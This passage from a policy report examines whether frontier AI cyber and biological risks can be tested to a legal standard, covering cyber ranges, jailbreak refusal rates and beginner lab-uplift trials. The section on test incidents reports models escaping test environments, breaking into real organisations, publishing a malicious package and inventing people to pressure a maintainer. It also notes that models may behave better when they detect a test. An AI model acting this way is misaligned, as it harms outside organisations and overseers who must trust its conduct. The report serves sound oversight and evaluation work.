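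Anthropic adopted such a scale in 2023, when it modeled the "AI Safety Levels" in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels. Amodei's doubts about requirements set in advance come from experience with this policy. The history suggests that a company can work with graded levels, but that whoever writes them will often guess wrong, and a federal scale would be slower to correct.

The other part of the plan depends less on good guesses. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards during development. They would look only at national security, not at content moderation or business decisions. The Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee weapons production.

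In ARI's fictional company, the resident team has ten to twelve members and is modelled on bank supervisors. They do not approve research or product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two. They also estimate how much of the company's research is now done by AI, to compare with its quarterly reports. The company must tell the government within four business days when a new agent takes over much of its evaluation work.

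The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Regulators with closer access to AI developers would therefore need the power to set and enforce deadlines. Resident examiners can also grow too friendly with the people they inspect, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one site.

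### Why release still matters

People who favour a check at release can accept most of these criticisms and still want the check. On release day, the number of people who can use a model may rise from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions, including criminals. Release also happens publicly on a known date, so a court can easily tell whether a company broke the rule. The start of internal use is harder to identify because researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training.

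Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release "at the true frontier" as one part of a larger system. It also calls for a debate on whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

The argument from exposure is strongest for child safety, because children use a model only after its release, and it is strong for most kinds of misuse. It is much weaker for theft, because a thief needs only one copy, and for a model that escapes its controls, because it could do harm without having any customers. Rules on security and containment would address those two dangers more directly, and an inspector could enforce them from the start of training without having to decide when internal use began.

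## Whether cyber risk can be tested to a standard

Hacking looks like the easiest of the three risks to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer. An evaluator hides a secret file on a practice machine, tells the model to fetch it, and compares what the model returns with the original.

A regulator would still have to decide how much cyber skill a model may have, which is hard because people need the same skill to repair software as to attack it.

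### How evaluators measure hacking skill

The simplest exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, which evaluators took from human hacking contests. The model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Evaluators sort the challenges by difficulty, run the model several times on each and report how often it succeeds. These tests need few resources and are repeatable, but each covers only one of the dozens of steps that a real attack chains together.

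Other tests use real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, starts from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It records how far a model gets towards a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Harder tests require the model to find zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Testers have no list of correct answers for these, and if the model finds a flaw, the maker needs to be warned. In one of OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days, which the company then disclosed to the software's maintainers, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

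The most realistic exercise is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must work through alone. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, from exploring the network to taking it over. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that led Amodei to ask for binding rules, on the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag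 challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

AISI limited each attempt on the range to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

The model got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that within about a month, a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A certificate based on the April results would have been out of date by mid-May, although the model still had the same name.

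From the April tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

### The newest results

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find one that the designers did not plan. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

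*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But unlike a real attacker, the models had no internet access. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for moving through a network, but because of the mistake, the result overstates how well the models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in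 the next version.

A cyber test can be run in days but may take months to build. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, so running a test fits easily into the 30 days that Hassabis proposes for a review. Zero Energy took five months to build. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models beat it the first time it was used. Car regulators can keep using a concrete barrier, which is as hard now as it was in 1967, but an examiner of cyber risk would need a steady supply of new ranges. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

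Two other sets of results help show what conclusions test scores can support. In July, AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) placed it well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target on ExploitBench, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports the results of testing that model on real software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber.

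| Test | Model | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 runs | Planted route, no defenders |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 runs | Same range |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 runs | Same range |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 tasks | Known flaws in V8 |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | Easy 63%, Medium 30%, Hard 39%, Elite 0% | Real software and hardware |
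| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | No planted route, no defenders, safeguards off |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | Same as above |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, with Sol scoring 17 percent on Hard and 15 percent on Medium. This may be chance, or it may mean that what people find difficult is a poor guide to what models find difficult. If so, a rule that allows models to solve Medium challenges but not Hard ones would make little sense.

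Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt that a model can do the task, but a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail twelve times in a row about 7 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, an examiner would need 299 runs without a success. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, those runs would cost about $128,000, which any frontier developer could afford, although failed runs may well cost more because they continue until the budget runs out. Even then, weak elicitation could explain the failures. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

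### Where to set the pass mark

The closest thing to a pass mark now in use is the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

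OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, AISI said its results supported that rating, and OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards. A Critical rating therefore doesn't mean a model is unfit for release, which makes it more like a hazard level than a pass mark.

The definition would also be open to dispute in a statute. Zero Energy has stronger defences than earlier ranges but no security team, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could argue that a network without one is not "hardened". A regulator could avoid this argument by naming the range and the number of successful runs allowed. That rule would be as objective as a crash test, but it would cover only one network, and a developer could train its models on similar ones.

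CAISI has a more general measure, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Each 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a certain task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. Chess ratings work the same way. Congress could already write a score on such a scale into law.

A cyber test score, unlike a crash-test score, lacks evidence connecting it to harm. Nobody yet knows at what score break-ins to computer systems start to rise, and the relation may not be simple. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges because criminals want easy money. They do well enough by exploiting flaws that are years old, and in September he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days.

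If he is right, much of the harm could come from models far below "Critical" that make ordinary crime cheaper. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, and a $50 run through Zero Energy suggests this may not be far off. Developers hold the best evidence on this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A regulator that collected such cases from every developer could begin to see which test scores predict real misuse.

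### One model, two products

A limit on hacking skill would also take useful tools away from defenders. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and the fix often comes faster when someone shows convincingly that an attacker could use the flaw. A ban on models that are too good at this would keep them from hospitals and power companies as well as from criminals.

Anthropic's current models show how a developer can try to separate the two groups. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

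If a law certified only the weights, Fable and Mythos would have to pass or fail together. If examiners tested the model with its safeguards off and failed it, the public would lose Fable, even though its safeguards might have worked. If they tested only Fable and passed it, Mythos would also be released, even though it lacks the filters that helped Fable pass.

A certificate would therefore have to cover a combination of weights, safeguards and permitted users. For Fable, examiners would mainly try to defeat the safeguards. For Mythos, they would look at how Anthropic vets applicants and monitors their use of the model. For both, they would check the security of the weights, since a thief would get the model without the safeguards or the user controls. Road law similarly requires a lorry to meet vehicle standards and its driver to hold a special licence.

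Examiners can put a number on safeguards too. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's refusals, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, somebody who tried 20 of them would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one through. (The US restrictions on Fable 5 in June followed a report of a single way around its safeguards.)

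Developers therefore add other layers of protection. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to users it has flagged as high-risk and reruns old jailbreaks to check that they still fail. A better measure than the refusal rate might be how many hours a skilled team needs to get useful help from the complete product before the company notices and closes the team's accounts.

None of these layers protects an open-weight model, so there the examiner is back to judging bare skill.

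### How quickly defenders can use a warning

A cyber test gives defenders a warning even if nobody blocks the model. How long they have to act depends on how soon somebody publishes an equally capable model for download. AISI found that on its tasks the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched leading closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which came out in June. Holding back a closed model would therefore protect defenders for perhaps half a year, unless the law also covered open-weight models from abroad.

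Half a year is long enough to fix a lot, as events in October showed. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after security researchers reported them following audits with OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says news of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves* (todb, 2026) lists the flaws among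 the month's "black swan cyber events".

In this case defenders with AI found the vulnerabilities first, and a rule that kept capable models from security researchers could have left the flaws for someone else to find. But the margin was narrow, and PHP had advantages that other software lacks, since its flaws were public news and large sites had staff who could act the same day. Small waterworks are slower to update their control systems. If criminals rely on flaws that are years old, as Sanabria thinks, then the slow part of defence is installing fixes that already exist, and early access to a model does not speed that up.

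British officials have drawn a similar conclusion. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped AISI with its ranges, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to every organisation, on the same day as the Zero Energy results. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already called testing "good but clearly insufficient", as quoted in Stan's *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026).

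### When the tests caused break-ins

A crash test cannot hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but in 2026 several organisations that were expected to be good at cyber testing ran tests that affected outsiders.

| Who ran the test | How models reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw | They entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
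| Anthropic, with an outside partner | A misconfiguration left a connection open | Claude models entered real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| AISI | AISI allowed access on purpose | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

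Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three it found, in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

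Anthropic first thought the models had reasonably mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, and it blamed the incidents mainly on faulty operations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it instead judged the behaviour misaligned. It had rerun the models from points midway through each incident, varying the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. An internal research model had stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

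AISI's case is harder to blame on a mistaken belief about the connection, because the agents were supposed to have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. In the worst of them, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Some of the task instructions were faulty and made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but the agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour.

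Before a model's release, examiners run it with the safeguards off, when it is most dangerous and nobody yet knows what it can do. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public Fable 5 would have blocked the three of these incidents it studied most closely. A law that required testing would therefore create more occasions for this kind of accident unless it also regulated the laboratories.

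Using an outside examiner doesn't guarantee safety either. Irregular built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is probably the most experienced government tester in the world. Both have since had to change how they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes new requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests altogether and resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

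That pause would have caused problems under a compulsory system. If every model must be tested before it goes on sale, an accident at the examiner's laboratory delays the whole industry. Under OpenAI's plan, the examiner would miss its deadlines, and every waiting model could go on sale untested.

The accidents led to a new kind of test. OpenAI now gives models a very hard or impossible task and records whether they go beyond their assigned limits. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time without its safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took seriously harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The trend is encouraging, but a model may behave better if it detects signs of a test, and Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulation's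 results apply to the real world.

### What a cyber standard could specify today

Enough is known to standardise the testing. A regulator could require each model to be tested on at least one range that its developer has never seen, with a fixed number of runs, a fixed token budget and a stated starting position. Examiners would repeat the test with safeguards off and on, for each group of customers. The rules for laboratories could be stricter. They could forbid open internet connections without a written reason, require live monitoring by someone with the power to stop a run, and demand proof beforehand that the task can be solved within its limits. AISI has already made or promised most of these changes.

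A standard could also require developers to take precautions when a model reaches a certain score. If a model broke into a range like Zero Energy in, say, half its runs, its developer might have to give software maintainers and critical services a month's head start, strengthen the protection of the model's weights and restrict the permissive version to vetted users. Officials could choose that threshold without claiming to know how much damage the model would do, because a mistake would mean a month's delay and some extra security. They could similarly set a minimum for safeguards, such as resisting a skilled team for a certain number of hours and blocking every jailbreak that examiners had already found.

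Nobody can yet justify a level of hacking skill above which a model should be kept off the market. AISI has not published results for models attacking a network that people are actively defending, and there is no established link between test scores and crimes. This gap is tolerable for closed models because the regulator can judge their safeguards and tighten them later. For open-weight models, the regulator can judge only the skill, and one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already available for download.

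## Whether biological risk can be tested to a standard

Every test of biological risk uses a stand-in, such as an exam question or a harmless experiment, because an examiner can't let a volunteer try to make a dangerous virus to see whether a model helps. Cyber tests can be more direct, since an examiner can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. In a biological test, somebody has to judge how well the result carries over to a weapon, and real biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record to check the test against.

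### From exam questions to laboratory work

Evaluators use four main stand-ins. Those lower in the table are closer to real laboratory work, and generally slower to run.

| Stand-in | What a high score or clear gain shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biology | The model knows the published facts | Anyone can look up many of the same facts |
| Expert questions about experiments that went wrong | The model can give advice that usually takes years of experience | Whether a beginner would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
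| Computer tasks for beginners, with and without a model | Beginners can get useful answers out of the model | Work with the hands |
| Harmless laboratory work by beginners, with and without a model | Beginners can turn the model's advice into results | Finding materials and a laboratory, and everything that follows the laboratory work |

Until recently, companies could help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, according to METR (2026). That argument began to fail in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. On one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts average 22 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's system card.

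A model that answers expert questions well may still not help a beginner much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks they could do at a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the internet group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. How much a model helps with short questions may therefore not predict how much it helps with a long project.

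### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

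Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring RNA. The materials for the tasks were harmless and unrelated, so nobody came close to making anything dangerous. Each participant received a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

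The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

The main measure was success at all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

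In the secondary results, however, people with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. That is weak evidence by itself, because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

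A more consistent sign is that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all tasks combined, they estimate that using a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Small gains at each step could add up. If a project had five independent steps and a model raised the chance of success at each step from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 3 percent to about 8 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the same able people tend to succeed at every step.

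### How large a trial would have to be

The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose 5 percent of beginners succeed without a model and 10 percent with one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 430 people:

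n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The first bracket contains the standard values for that significance level and power. The second measures how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference in success rates. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. It would need about 340 people per group, and they had about 76.

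The researchers had planned for a jump in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, which 75 people per group would usually be enough to detect. At the success rate they observed, they calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a result of "no significant difference" was likely even if the models had doubled them. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the models did not have a large effect, and says that measuring the size of the effect precisely would take more people.

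Staff and time are bigger obstacles to a larger trial than money. The completed trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead it. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million, but probably less because most of the costs are fixed.

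Such a trial would not fit into a 30-day review before release. METR instead proposes running one about every six months, covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests are good predictors. If a trial turned out badly, developers could tighten the safeguards on a released model, unless its weights were open.

A regulator could also use fewer participants by choosing tasks at which more beginners succeed. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 30 to 60 percent takes only about 40 people per group, but an easier task is a worse stand-in for building a virus.

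### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The beginners may have failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, in which case better models may not help them much. But if the cause was bad advice from the models, the poor results are no longer reassuring now that the models have improved.

Some of the evidence fits the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

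*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence for the second. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. By the trial's count, 56 people had requested the correct materials but only 12 finished, so the hands-on work looked like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces of DNA and then used them. Only 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

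The higher figure probably overstates how well beginners in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, it shows that wrong advice caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

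In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as something for the future. The best evidence that AI gives beginners little help in the laboratory therefore comes from models more than a year old.

### How Anthropic decides without proof

Developers have to make release decisions before anyone can run such a trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

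- **CB-1, non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

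For CB-1, Anthropic adds protections without waiting for proof that a model passes the threshold. It first did so with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, and it has treated stronger models the same way since. The system card for Mythos 5.1 states that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, but Anthropic applies the protections anyway. They include real-time filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights.

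This precaution makes sense because a missed danger could kill a great many people, while a false alarm blocks some legitimate questions. The harm from false alarms is still considerable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company was evidently willing to allow most of the work its filters had been stopping.

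CB-2 applies only if the company judges that the model can stand in for a top specialist, and the evidence is mostly expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such wide disagreement, the result could depend on which experts are chosen.

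A second exercise gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, and only two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to prove much, and the task was defensive. But with a model's help, the generalists nearly matched the specialists, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

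Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature and overconfident estimates. It had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave both models wider safeguards than CB-1 alone would have required.

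Two newer models received the same verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. For Mythos 5.2, teams again worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model is below CB-2. But he asks what higher number would have changed the answer, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

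A regulator would need an answer to his question before turning CB-2 into law. Anthropic has described the weaknesses that keep its models below the threshold, but not how much improvement would put one over it. MCNAIR, in an outside review, also notes that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which are hard to repeat for every release. Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. The update may well be an improvement, but a single company could not change a legal standard on its own.

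### Testing the safeguards instead

Examiners can test safeguards more directly than capability, because they can observe whether a model refuses a request but must use proxies to measure what it could help someone do. SecureBio's BioTIER test consists of 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates and sorted into three tiers. The top tier covers the few topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, the middle tier covers work that should be open to verified researchers, and the lowest covers biology that everyone should be able to ask about. A model gets one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones, so a developer can't do well by blocking all of biology.

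The scores can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers in October and November. Most results were stable, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent within days. That change probably helped biologists, but a drop of that size in the other score would be dangerous, and a test done only before release would miss it.

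A list of prompts measures only how a model responds to people who ask plainly, so examiners have to test separately how long its safeguards would hold against a skilled team, as with cyber safeguards. Anthropic also cannot use filters to decide which biomedical researchers to trust with Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Anthropic described five such cases in September. They do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, but they show why a trial with undergraduates covers only part of the risk, and why scientific credentials alone are a poor basis for granting access.

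### Controls outside the model

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing its sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight one, and even if the customer used no AI.

DNA screening is also easier to inspect than a model. An examiner could send a supplier harmless test orders that should trigger the check and count how many the supplier catches. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in screening and in federal rules for risky research. She notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases, without legal safeguards in place.

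AI may also weaken the screening. Anthropic tests whether a model can design orders that would get past it. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten target organisms. The company plans to drop this test because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that might. A regulator would find it harder to drop a test it had written into law.

Accidents are a separate problem. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories without proper safety systems. A filter that looks for bad intentions would not stop them, because they mean no harm. Better laboratory safety would do more to prevent accidents. Governments can also prepare for an outbreak whatever its cause. The British government and companies have committed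 up to £300 million to a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

### Writing a biological standard now

A regulator could start with the presumption Anthropic already applies to its own models. If a model without safeguards beat the average virologist on troubleshooting questions its developer had never seen, the law would presume that it could help beginners with known weapons and require the developer to protect it accordingly. The developer could overturn this presumption with a laboratory trial large enough to rule out a specified improvement in beginners' performance, such as a doubling. Most frontier models would probably beat the average virologist, so the test would determine which developers must take precautions but would not rank the leading models by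 danger.

The standard could then set minimum scores for safeguards, both for refusing hazardous requests and for answering benign ones. Examiners would repeat the test without warning after release. They would also give a skilled team a set number of hours to try to bypass the safeguards. Developers could jointly pay for a laboratory trial every six months, with the number of participants and the measure of success fixed in advance. DNA suppliers would have to screen their orders and pass regular checks with test orders.

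For novel weapons, a standard could regulate only how the judgement is made. It could require a panel to be a certain size, to be chosen by someone other than the developer, and to use the same scenarios and rating scale for each model. The panel would state beforehand which ratings would cross the threshold.

Open-weight models would be the hardest to regulate this way, because users can remove the refusals. A developer whose model met the first condition would have to keep the weights private, prove its case with a trial, or make sure that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. For the last option, Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, mentions experiments with filtering the training data and making a trained model "unlearn" material. An examiner would have to check that users could not cheaply train the knowledge back in.

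## Whether child safety can be tested to a standard

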